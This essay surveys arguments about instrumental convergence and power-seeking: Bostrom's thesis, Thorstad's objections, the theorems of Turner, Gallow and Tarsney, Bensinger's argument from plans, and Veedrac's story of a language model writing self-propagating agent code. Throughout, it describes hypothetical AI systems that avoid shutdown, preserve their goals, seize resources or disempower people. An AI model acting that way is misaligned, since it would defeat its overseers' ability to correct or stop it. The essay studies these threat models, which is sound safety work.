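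The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours in order to run trials. Thorstad put the idea to the language model GPT-4o, which refused and gave the right moral reasons. This shows that a system need not follow a badly worded instruction literally. It is much weaker evidence about motivation, because an agent can understand what people object to and not care. Thorstad acknowledged that a system planning to disempower humanity would have no reason to admit it.

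The best reply to Thorstad accepts that extreme goals are rare. If one independently trained system in a thousand has such a goal, and developers deploy a thousand of them, the chance that at least one has it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If that system is capable enough, it may be able to cause a catastrophe on its own. The argument therefore needs convergence to describe only how the exceptional agent would behave, not the typical one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, also use convergence fairly modestly. They wrote that it "suggests" AI systems will seek power, and listed it as one of three challenges to the hope of aligning them.

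The reply has force, but its arithmetic should count separately trained models, because a million copies of one model are not a million independent draws. With 20 separately trained models, the chance that at least one has an extreme goal falls to about 2%, although all copies of that model would share the goal. And in a world with a thousand capable systems, the one with the extreme goal might have 999 opponents, so it would need some advantage over them as well as a motive.

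### Can an agent rationally drop its goal?

Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. Unless she presses a button today, she will wake up tomorrow without that goal and never finish the wall. Bostrom's reasoning implies that she should press it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require her to.

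They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing those ends for good reasons. Bostrom's thesis can use only means-rationality, because it is supposed to apply to agents with almost any end. Marian paints today, when she wants the wall blue, and doesn't paint tomorrow, when she no longer wants it blue. She never has a goal without taking the means to it, so they conclude that dropping a goal does not in itself violate means-rationality.

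The argument fits a popular account on which instrumental rationality forbids only the combination of having an end, believing that some means is necessary for it, and not intending to take that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* notes that there are three ways to avoid this combination. A student who wants to pass an exam, believes that she must study and has no intention of studying can start studying, stop wanting to pass, or persuade herself that studying isn't necessary. One objection is that the account treats all three as equally good, when the last seems plainly less rational.

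Critics replied to Southan and colleagues in a discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on the forum LessWrong. One critic, who had adapted Marian from an example in the paper, argued that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses it. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They answered that abandoning a goal can't make someone fail to achieve it while they still have it, because the failure comes only after they have given it up. The critic responded that people are means-irrational when they neglect the means necessary to their goal, whether or not they later fail at a goal they still have.

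The critic seems right about Marian. If she wanted to be at a wedding on Friday and on Monday cancelled her ticket for the only train, she would make her mistake on Monday. Southan and colleagues can accept this because she will still want to be at the wedding when Friday comes, but they need to explain why losing that goal before then should excuse her.

Other commenters asked which goal an agent uses to judge the future. Write s_t for the state of the world on day t, V₀ for the agent's present goal and V_t for whatever goal it has on day t. It could maximise either of these:

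- by its present goal: V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …
- by its goal at the time: V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

An agent that wants paperclips could make ten a day for ten days, or it could switch after the first day to wanting and making ten cakes a day. If it judges both options by its present goal, staying scores 100 and switching scores 10, so it will protect the goal. If it judges each day by the goal it holds that day, both options score 100 and it is indifferent. But as one commenter pointed out, this second kind of agent would switch at once if it could adopt a trivially easy goal that scored 1,000 a day. The same commenter knew of no satisfactory way to formalise an agent that doesn't mind having its goal changed.

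Southan answered that the paper isn't about any particular utility function and makes no prediction. Southan grants that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, so keeping it is usually rational; the claim is only that dropping it isn't irrational. A prediction that AI systems will usually keep their goals can therefore still hold, even if rationality doesn't require them to. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out the standard argument that an agent fixated on maximising a utility function, and able to foresee the effects of its actions, will never choose to alter that function. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, found that instrumental rationality favours keeping one's desires even when those desires are chosen at random.

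The timing problem does show, however, that the argument for goal preservation relies on an assumption about how the agent plans. Goal preservation follows if the agent judges the future by its present goal, as we usually imagine planners doing. It doesn't follow from means-rationality alone, so Bostrom and Omohundro can't assume that every possible superintelligence would preserve its goals. Southan found it plausible that developers will build agents that judge the future by their present goals, but regarded that as a different, narrower argument.

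### What "other things equal" leaves out

A limited goal does not by itself limit the resources an agent will seek. Bostrom's example is an agent that aims to make 32 paperclips and can always use more resources to check that it has succeeded. Suppose it is 99.9% sure, and another check would make it 99.99% sure. If it places no value on the resources the check uses, it will run the check and then look for resources to check again. But the check adds only 0.0009 to its chance of success, so the agent would stop if it valued those resources at even 0.001 on the same scale. A bounded goal therefore restrains an agent when the agent also values the resources it would use, and even a very small value can be enough.

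Arbital accepts that an agent might take only the minimum it needs if its task fits inside a limited region of space and time, needs limited effort, and includes a penalty for side effects. It treats such agents as special cases that somebody has to engineer, because most goals one could write in a simple programming language lack these features. But developers don't choose goals at random, and Arbital itself says that convergence is not a prediction about what any laboratory will build.

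Having several goals makes a difference only if a means to one would harm another. An agent that wants to play both chess and draughts still benefits from more computers. Thorstad's bank example works because robbing the bank would damage other things Thorstad values. The size of the gain matters too. The agent that would disempower humanity for 1,001 factories would not do so if the value of factories levelled off at 100.

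A large enough gain can outweigh a competing goal, but a side-constraint rules an action out whatever the agent would gain. An agent with an absolute rule against theft won't rob a bank for a million pounds or for a billion. However, the wording of a side-constraint can leave loopholes. Arbital gives the example of an AI system whose designers make it value having an off-switch. The system may keep its own switch but build successors without one.

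Short time horizons can also remove the incentive to seize power. If doing so takes a year, an agent that cares only about the next hour has no reason to start. Discounting weakens the incentive more gradually. An agent that values each day 10% less than the day before would value a reward 60 days away at less than a five-hundredth of the same reward today, so a slow takeover would have to offer an enormous reward. Bostrom pointed out that discounting need not stop an expansion permanently, because an agent also discounts the resources it would spend launching a probe in the distant future. Its decision depends on the delay between spending those resources and receiving the benefit. An agent that never looks past its next action also has no instrumental reason to keep its goal, which might make it easier to correct and easier for somebody else to take over.

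The claim that power is useful "other things equal" sets aside the effort and delay involved in getting it, as well as the agent's other goals and constraints. That is fine for Goal Realization, which only compares having more power with having less. But Goal Pursuit is about agents that have to get the power, and getting it changes those other factors.

Whether an agent should seize resources also depends on whether anyone resists. Arbital argues that a paperclip maximiser would do better by taking all the matter within reach than by trading and respecting property, but its example is an "initially unopposed" superintelligence. Suppose an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi does face opposition. It can rent enough computers from people to get 1,000 units of work, or try to seize enough for 10,000 and get nothing if it fails. If seizure has a 5% chance of success, its expected yield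 is 500 units, so the agent should rent. If the chance rises to 20%, the expected yield is 2,000 units, so the agent should seize the computers even though its goal hasn't changed. Bostrom warned of this kind of change, in which an agent stops cooperating once seizure would produce more digits.

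## What the power-seeking theorems prove

To claim that most goals give an agent reason to survive or seek power, we need a way to count goals. Several researchers have proposed one and proved theorems with it. The main disagreement is over what such a count implies about the agents people will build.

### A robot with an off switch

Suppose a robot at a junction can either switch itself off for good or walk into a hall. From the hall, it can enter the kitchen or the study, or it can stay put. The doors lock behind it, so it can never go back. It has four possible end states: off, in the hall, in the kitchen or in the study.

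Now choose the robot's goal at random by giving each end state a reward, a number for how good that state is by the robot's goal. If the rewards are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest one. A robot that cares only about where it ends up will therefore switch itself off with probability 1/4. With k other end states:

P(shutdown is best) = 1/(k + 1)

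With 99 other end states, shutdown has a 1% probability of ranking above all of them. The robot doesn't need to fear death for this to be true.

By the same calculation, the robot has only a one-in-four chance of ending up in the study. Shutting down rules out all the other end states at the first step, whereas walking into the hall rules out just one.

### Power, and what "most" means

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) extended this kind of reasoning to Markov decision processes. In these models, the world is in one of a finite number of states, the agent's action determines the probabilities of the next state, and the agent collects the reward of every state it visits. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1. The theorems are about optimal policies, which earn at least as much discounted reward as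 any other policy.

They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they took the best result the agent could get from a state s and averaged it over many reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the discounted reward that an optimal policy for R would earn from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next, and the factor in front rescales the result to the size of a single reward. If rewards are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the robot's power when it is off is 1/2, because it can only get that state's reward, which averages 1/2. Its power in the hall is 3/4, the average of the highest of three such rewards.

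These averages depend on which reward functions we include. If we included only the goal of being off, the off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues avoided this problem by taking any reward function and rearranging its rewards among the states in every possible way. Suppose the robot's end states have rewards of 10, 7, 4 and 1. There are 24 ways to arrange these numbers. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and another end state gets it in the other 18. An inequality holds for "most" reward functions, written ≥most, if, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many arrangements satisfy it as satisfy its reverse.

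The two main results compare what an agent can do from different positions. Each policy produces a pattern of discounted visits to the states. F(s) is the set of all patterns available from s, and F(s, a) is the set of those produced by policies that take action a first. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every pattern in F(s′) into a pattern in F(s).

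- *Extra options tend to bring extra power.* POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) whenever F(s) contains a copy of F(s′).
- *Keeping options open tends to be optimal.* If F(s, a) contains a copy of F(s, a′), and the agent can reach the states that follow only through a or a′, then P(a is optimal) ≥most P(a′ is optimal).

Both results hold for every γ and apply to the robot. If we swap the names "off" and "hall", staying off becomes staying in the hall, and the hall also leads to two rooms.

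"At least as many" allows a tie. At γ = 0 the robot considers only the next step, so it compares the reward for being off with the reward for being in the hall, and each is higher in 12 of the 24 arrangements. With these rewards, the split becomes 18 to 6 once γ is above 2/3. The naming condition is also hard to satisfy in realistic environments. Turner and colleagues proved a more widely applicable result for agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. Such an agent tends not to end up in any particular state where it could stay for ever, if another such state is available. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a nearby ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while fleeing keeps thousands of other end states available.

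An action that gives an agent more power can be less likely to be optimal. In one published example, going north offers three final outcomes and a power of 3/4, while going north-east offers only two of those outcomes and a power of 2/3. But with random rewards, going north-east is optimal two-thirds of the time, because going north is a longer route to the two shared outcomes and is worth taking only when the third is best.

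### Procedures that need not be optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, because real systems rarely find optimal policies. It considers any procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and gives a probability for each set of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement turns every θ that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. If n rearrangements do this and never produce the same parameter twice, then at least n times as many arrangements of θ make B more likely than A as make A more likely than B.

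For the robot, let A be shutdown and B be the other three end states. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, we can swap that reward with the hall's, the kitchen's or the study's. These three swaps give n = 3, which matches the ratio of 18 arrangements to six.

A perfect maximiser is retargetable in this sense, and so is a simple learner that tries actions, estimates their rewards and settles on the one with the highest estimate. Even a procedure that ignores θ and picks an end state at random trivially meets the definition. It would switch the robot off only a quarter of the time, so it "tends to seek power" as Turner and Tadepalli use the phrase, but we would not expect it to resist an engineer who tried to switch it off.

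The theorem doesn't cover procedures that always make the same choice or that aren't good enough to reach the alternatives, because neither kind is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli discussed Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room, so no rearrangement of the rewards for items elsewhere can make it leave. An algorithm that can explore a few more rooms takes a key in the first room and stays there if the key's reward is higher than that of a sword further on, but leaves to fetch the sword if the two rewards are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that more impressive algorithms will usually be more retargetable, since people want algorithms that can learn many different tasks.

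The result also depends on whether the parameter assigns rewards to actions or to later outcomes. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the procedure chooses by rewards attached to actions, four-fifths of the possible arrangements of those rewards favour a different action, and the player dies. Most arrangements favour survival only when the rewards attach to later outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli thought that procedures retargetable only over actions were less worrying, but also less useful.

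### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad objected that these theorems are about the wrong premise. The theorems suggest that an agent would avoid being switched off. This helps explain why people might fail to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that an agent would try to do so. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also wrote that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power in their sense disempowers others.

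The argument that an agent keeps the most options open by taking as much as it can may not fill the gap, because removing humanity could also close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Relying on the word "power" may not fill it either. In the formal sense, an agent gains power whenever it gets into a better position to achieve its goals, and Thorstad pointed out that its goal might be to save the whales.

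This objection seems right about what the theorems establish, but it matters less for someone who already has another reason to expect a dangerous goal. That person can still use the theorems more narrowly, to explain why the off switch might not solve the problem.

### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection is that if the count were a good guide to behaviour, we could easily remove the danger by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland. Dreamland is a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep in different ways. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland.

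If we replace the robot's off state with m Dreamland states and give each an independent random reward, the best end state is in Dreamland with probability m/(m + 3). With nine Dreamland states this is 75%, and with 97 it is 97%. The reasoning that led us to expect the robot to avoid shutdown now leads us to expect it to shut itself away in Dreamland.

If defenders of the theorems accept this, then teaching AI systems about Dreamland would be an easy solution to the danger. They might answer that developers would train a robot to stay out of Dreamland, because one that counts sheep all day is useless. That may well be true, but it relies on what training does rather than on how many goals favour each option.

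The defender could instead say that a sensible agent would see how similar the Dreamland states are and value them equally. If all 97 have the same reward, the probability of entering falls back to 1/4. Thorstad had considerable sympathy for this reply but argued that it gives up on counting. If we can merge the Dreamland states because they are alike, we have to ask whether the other states are alike too. A robot that only wants to calculate digits of pi may value the hall, the kitchen and the study equally. If it does, the chance that shutdown is best rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

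The defender's best reply is probably that the two cases differ in substance. Goals about the outside world distinguish between many of the futures in which an agent keeps acting there, but hardly ever between ways of counting sheep in Dreamland's sealed network. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, gets none whichever way it counts. This reply is plausible, but it depends on a view about which goals agents are likely to have, and the counting argument was supposed to work without one.

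### Goals an agent could have had

Thorstad also questioned why we should infer anything about an agent from rearranged goals that it doesn't have. Suppose Thorstad could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. In 18 of the 24 arrangements of these numbers, one of the crimes has the highest value. Adding more crimes would raise that proportion, but it wouldn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one, because Thorstad's upbringing did not produce those values at random.

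Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They noted that some arrangements may be more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but added that it might be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. On this view, the count is a starting point for someone who knows nothing else about the agent. Thorstad thought we would know a lot more, and that even imperfect moral learning would teach a superintelligent agent that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But an agent can learn this without caring about it, so Thorstad's objection also depends on how well training shapes what an agent wants.

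### What random desires favour

Gallow assumed for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and asked which choices would then become more likely. Each possible course of the world gets a value, drawn independently of the others from a distribution that is symmetric around a shared average. Because the description of a world includes the agent's choice, an agent that wants digits of pi can also dislike interrupting its calculations to take over the planet.

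Under these assumptions, an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. With three or more options, though, some can be more likely than others to be the agent's favourite. Gallow found three such biases.

The agent leans towards options that leave less to chance. If an option leads to one world for certain, its value can be extremely high or extremely low, but a gamble's value is an average over several worlds, so it tends to fall in the middle. The option whose value has the widest spread is the most likely to be either the best or the worst. For normally distributed desires, this spread is proportional to √ΣP(W)², where P(W) is the probability of each world W if the agent takes that option. The square root is 1 for a certain result and about 0.71 for a fair coin toss between two worlds.

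The agent also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it will later choose between a and b, but could first adopt new desires that would make it choose a. If it keeps its present desires, it gets whichever of a and b it now prefers. If it changes them, it gets a third outcome, which is a with changed desires. When the values of these three outcomes are drawn from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two-thirds of the time.

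Finally, the agent tends to take actions that leave it more choices later. In a game that offers five prizes, one per day, and ends when the agent takes one, it will wait on the first day with probability 4/5, by the same calculation as for the robot.

Gallow did not find a general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which are survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. The results of enhancement and new technology are hard to predict, so the bias against leaving things to chance may even make an agent less likely to pursue them. A bias towards more choices is also not a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. More plans begin with playing than with ending the game, so an agent with random desires that commits to a plan at the start will probably play.

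The biases can also be weak. In Gallow's illustration of the preference for certainty, three options have probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%, where an unbiased choice would give each one-third. In any single decision with n options, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three options, each therefore has a probability of at least 25% and at most 50%. The most likely option on a long list can still be very unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few will say either.

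A commenter on *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft of Gallow's paper, objected that the result about pairs of options is misleading when the options are whole plans. In the prize game, taking today's prize is as likely to be better than "wait, then take tomorrow's" as it is to be worse, but four of the five plans begin by waiting. If most of the best plans began with "improve technology", that would be instrumental convergence, even if each plan in any pair were equally likely to be the better one. Gallow replied that power-seeking plans gain from being more numerous and lose from being less predictable, and that it was hard to say which effect would be larger.

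The commenter then proposed a case designed to avoid both effects. An agent can change features of the world by 0.01 at a time, or spend one step on technology and afterwards change them by 0.1 at a time. It has the same number of actions either way, and nothing is random. The commenter thought technology would still give the agent a clear advantage. That doesn't follow if every course of the world has its own independent value, as Gallow assumed, because equally many courses begin with each action. It is much more plausible if similar worlds have similar values, because the agent can then tell which direction is better, and technology takes it further in that direction.

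Other commenters thought the independence assumption was unrealistic for this reason. Dropping it would strengthen the case for convergence here and also answer Dreamland. But how strong the case becomes depends on which worlds the agent treats as similar.

### Ranking positions by power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) reached a more favourable result. The agent faces a finite sequence of choices and chance events and maximises its expected utility. Its goal comes from a symmetric distribution, meaning that rearranging a goal's utilities among the outcomes doesn't change its probability. The distribution doesn't rule out any region of possible goals, and it gives zero probability to an agent indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney did not assume that utilities are independent.

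An agent has more power, in this sense, when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and something more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. The result is stronger when a position extends the agent's abilities in every direction. Suppose an agent can bring about whichever of three outcomes it likes with probability 60%, with the rest split equally between the other two, and a better computer would raise this to 80%. Any agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes will want the computer, and will accept a small enough risk to get it. Tarsney also proved that power remains convergent, though agents are no longer certain to choose it, when a position extends their abilities in every direction only after we rename the outcomes.

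Tarsney argued that this partly vindicates the claim about survival. An agent can't affect what happens once it no longer exists, but if it survives, it can presumably get the same result as not existing by doing nothing. Free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Gallow would not accept the step about survival, because an agent that cares about its own choices may regard surviving and doing nothing as a different outcome from not existing. Tarsney allowed that an aversion to seeking power could stop an agent from choosing it, but suggested that if we know nothing about the agent, an attraction to power is just as likely.

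In most real choices, each option allows things that the other doesn't. Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. The proof uses an example like the following, with four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can veto any one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the other three at 1/6 each.

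| Agent's goal | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the veto, while one that is hard to please wants the boost. By symmetry, each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, but this doesn't determine which kind of agent is more common. To predict the choice, we need to know more about where the goals come from.

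This problem matters less when an agent could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for any goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. But whether the agent should try to get it still depends on its chance of success. Suppose it values the four outcomes at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Absolute power would give it 0.8, and a failed attempt would leave it with 0.2. If it can expect 0.5 without trying, it should try when its chance of success is above 50%. If it can expect 0.7, it needs a chance above 83%.

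Tarsney concluded that instrumental convergence may tell us little about agents with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope for near-complete control. The prediction that agents will seek power is therefore best supported, like Bostrom's prediction about a singleton, for an agent with little to fear from rivals.

An agent can also gain this kind of power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagined a group of friends ordering a pizza, each willing to go along with anyone's suggestion, so that each has absolute power over the toppings. If they want different toppings and won't give way, one person's power comes partly at the others' expense.

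### What training does to the count

Gallow and Tarsney both draw goals from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance. Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for any reward function, but using them to predict behaviour requires treating the function's rearrangements as about equally likely. Without some such assumption, counting 18 arrangements against six does not give a probability.

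Training is unlikely to preserve the symmetry. Suppose the robot's developers train it to prefer being off, and this makes each of the six arrangements with shutdown at the top 27 times as likely as each of the others. The robot then switches itself off with probability 90%, although 18 of the 24 arrangements still rank something else highest. Training can also lower the probability. A robot rewarded only for work in the kitchen may be less likely to rank shutdown highest than a robot with random preferences. If each of the same six arrangements becomes a third as likely as each of the others, the probability of shutdown falls from 25% to 10%.

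The theorems don't show which of these is more realistic. As one commenter on Gallow's draft argued, the only distribution over goals that isn't arbitrary is the one that actual training produces, and it is far from obvious that this one is dangerous. It isn't obviously safe either. Tarsney gave no argument that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, but noted that a default tendency to seek power matters if developers can't be confident before deployment that training has removed it. Tarsney wrote that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

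An agent's goal may also differ from the reward function used to train it. The reward signal changes a network during training, but the trained system need not pursue reward, as Turner and Tadepalli acknowledged. They expected that different reward functions would give a highly capable agent different internal goals, but called this speculation. If they are wrong, counting reward functions is not a way to count goals. Turner's later argument is about the plans that achieve a hard task and does not start from a distribution over goals.

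## Whether convergence needs an agent

The power-seeking theorems rest on counting goals, or parameters that stand in for goals, so they have little bearing on a system without goals. Someone who thinks that strong optimisation is dangerous in itself needs either a version of the argument that works without goals or a reason to expect strong optimisers to acquire them.

### Systems that do the job and stop

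*Against Instrumental Convergence* (2018), a forum post, accepts that a system built to maximise a simple quantity would protect itself and gather resources, but denies that most possible minds are like this. Suppose we drew programs at random and kept only those that could run a paperclip factory well enough to pass a test. Most would run the factory about as well as the test required and have nothing else in common. One might go on to fill the universe with paperclips. Another might finish its work and then run an empty loop or write Harry Potter fan fiction.

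A common reply is that any consistent agent maximises some utility function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is. The post accepts that this may be true, but argues that such a function may only restate the agent's whole decision procedure. For example, a vending machine "maximises" a function that gives a 1 to whatever the machine does in each situation. That includes doing nothing while somebody unplugs it, so the function gives us no reason to expect the machine to resist.

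One commenter thought that convergence needs much less than a utility function. A program may only need to work backwards from a result to the steps that would produce it, which programmers call backchaining. Such a program could identify power as something that would make many more results possible. Arbital's definition has a similar condition, since it says an agent has an instrumental strategy when it selects a policy because it expects the policy to achieve some later state. Backchaining is so useful that we should expect most capable systems to do some of it.

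The post's author answered with an ordinary chess program, which works backwards from checkmate but never searches for actions off the board, such as drugging its opponent. Another commenter replied that convergence still occurs inside the game, where the program will often make moves that help with many different plans. On this view, the dangerous programs are those that plan in terms of the natural world. That seems right, but it means planning leads a system to seek resources only if the system can represent them and has some way to get them.

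The author also distinguished the training process from the system it produces. Suppose a random change to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, made it try to get more computers. This wouldn't help it win simulated games, so training would probably discard the change. But if training included episodes in which somebody switched the system off and it scored nothing, training would favour versions that resisted being switched off. The AlphaZero example is less reassuring about a system trained to finish long tasks on real computers, where extra time, memory or access may well raise the score.

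The author admitted that they had not verified any of these claims about what most minds are like. When a commenter asked what "random" meant, the author suggested starting with all programs, giving shorter ones more weight, and discarding those that failed some fairly simple test.

### The argument from plans

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also imagined a random draw weighted by length, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he drew plans instead of minds. A plan here is any sequence of actions that pushes the world towards some state that is hard enough to reach, and the actions can include thoughts and written text. Suppose all we know about a randomly drawn plan is that it would achieve a superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing a way to run a fast copy of a human brain on a computer.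 Bensinger expected that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, for three reasons:

1. The task is so hard that succeeding usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things.
2. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and removes potential threats.
3. People's bodies, food, water and air are resources, and people are potential threats because they could build a rival AI.

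If this is right, the danger comes from the task, whether or not an agent produced the plan. The two random draws differ mainly in the test applied afterwards. Running one factory adequately is easy enough that a program can do it without doing anything else, whereas Bensinger chose a task that he thought almost no harmless plan could achieve.

The argument depends mostly on the second reason. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one candidate plan in 1,000 includes seizing resources on a huge scale, and that half of those plans succeed. If only one in 10,000 of the other plans succeeds, about 83% of all successful plans include the seizure. If one in 100 of the others succeeds, the figure drops to about 5%. The argument therefore requires both that seizing resources helps and that success without it is extremely rare.

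The first reason is weaker than it looks, because having the means to do something dangerous is different from doing it. For example, a plan for treating a hospital's patients will normally involve stocking a pharmacy with enough drugs to kill them all.

Bensinger acknowledged that nobody generates plans by drawing them at random. He contrasted random plans with those that a civilisation of brilliant humans would produce, and wrote that neither is a very good approximation of machine learning. But he thought machine learning was closer to the random draw in the ways that matter. We trust human plans because they are weak, or because they come from brains with much shared machinery that AI systems lack. One commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objected that training favours simple networks, so we should at least imagine drawing from those. The commenter wasn't sure how much this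 mattered, and simple networks are not obviously safe.

### A language model that writes an agent

The pseudonymous writer Veedrac reached a similar conclusion through a story, in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022). The story is about a language model with no wants, no memory between prompts and about ten seconds' worth of coherent thought at a time. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends two online shops. When the owner asks for a better way, the model replies with a few lines of code that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for a program to carry out each one, and run all the programs.

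A hidden motive isn't needed to explain this answer. The model only has to draw on the facts that language models can write simple programs and that running many of them is an effective way to try out many ideas. It has no information about how its owner runs it, so the command it gives for calling itself is a plausible guess.

In the story the owner doesn't run the code, but Veedrac describes what might have happened otherwise. It might have crashed, or placed a dozen annoying orders. But one of the calls might also have produced a suggestion for coordinating the programs better. Later calls could add a record of the time left, spread to other computers on the network and store results in a shared database. Eventually one branch, better organised than the rest, could shut the others down. All the improvement would be in the programs around the model, which would be no more intelligent than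 before.

The story makes a good case that a system without goals can produce one that has them, but it doesn't show convergence without an agent. Veedrac accepted that even the first few lines of code were an agent, since they had a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it, and everything that looks like seeking power happens after somebody runs that code. A rule against running such code would have protected the owner, but would give little protection today, when developers routinely put language models in loops of this kind because the loops are useful.

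Veedrac then imagined the owner closing off one route after another. When the model is forbidden to call itself, it suggests calling another model. If it is asked only for advice on building a factory, it helps to invent self-replicating machines that anyone with the right string of data could turn into a weapon. If it is asked to stick to ordinary technology, it improves computers so much that somebody else builds a dangerous AI. The last two stories involve no agent until people use what the model has given them. They show that knowledge can be dangerous, but this is a different danger from instrumental convergence, because nothing in them seeks resources or protects itself.

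A very good answer can also be harmless. One commenter pointed out that the ability to measure something to the nearest atom might be dangerous, but the measurement itself would only be a number on paper. Another, on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, said that agency and optimisation power are clearly not independent on any reasonable definition of the two. The bit measure does separate them, since a toddler can score highly on it by opening a safe by luck. But a system that hits small targets reliably across many unfamiliar situations probably needs some of what we call agency.

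### How a plan gets chosen

Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, replied to the argument from plans in January 2026. Turner first distinguished instrumental convergence, which is a claim about most goals, from Bensinger's claim that most plans that achieve a hard goal are dangerous. People had been using the same name for both. Turner called Bensinger's claim *success-conditioned convergence* because it considers only the plans that succeed.

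The second claim seems to be purely about the world, with no assumptions about what an AI is like inside. Turner agreed that the world limits which results are possible. Suppose you have a few minutes in a corridor with a one-way door at each end, one leading to apples and the other to bananas. You can't eat both, whatever your preferences, but the corridor doesn't determine which door you go through.

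To predict that, we need what Turner called a plan-generating function, a rule f that takes the set of possible plans and returns one. Turner argued that people who locate the danger in the task tacitly assume this rule:

f(all plans) = the plan with the highest probability of success

Now suppose we add a constraint that correctly excludes every dangerous plan. The system will still return a plan, though perhaps one that is less likely to work. The difference is the alignment tax:

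alignment tax = P(success of the best plan) − P(success of the best safe plan)

If the best plan overall has a 90% chance of success and the best safe plan has an 80% chance, choosing the safe plan lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. A system that also cares about safety may accept that reduction, but one that cares only about success would reject the safe plan even if the difference were a hundredth of a point.

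At one extreme, no safe plan can succeed, so the danger comes from the task itself. Turner's example is torturing everyone forever, and neither Bensinger nor the others Turner was answering think that inventing a technology is like that. At the other extreme, the tax is zero, and any danger comes from how the system chooses. Most ambitious tasks presumably fall in between. Even where the tax is high, predicting that an AI will choose an unsafe plan to avoid it requires a separate claim about the AI.

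A defender could drop the assumption that the AI maximises its chance of success and claim only that most successful plans are dangerous, but "most" requires some way of weighting the plans. Bensinger weighted them by length, and someone else might weight them equally. Turner argued that using either weighting to predict what an AI will do assumes something about how it finds plans. For example, an AI that is averse to lying will settle on a different plan from an AI that hates people.

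A commenter replied with an example from physics. Two equal containers of gas are joined by an open sliding door, and somebody closes it. With many particles, it is very unlikely that more than 55% of them will end up on the left. The natural explanation is that very few of the possible arrangements put that many there. The chance is about 14% with 100 particles, about 0.07% with 1,000, and less than 1 in 10²³ with 10,000. In principle, a device could track the particles and open and shut the door to let them through in one direction only, but the explanation still holds when an ordinary person closes the door. In the same way, the scarcity of safe plans might be a good first explanation of why an actual AI's plan would be lethal, even though somebody could in principle build an AI that chose differently.

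Turner still objected to blaming the space of plans itself rather than how we draw plans from it. The commenter accepted that how plans are drawn matters, and took no firm view on whether real AI systems resemble the ordinary door.

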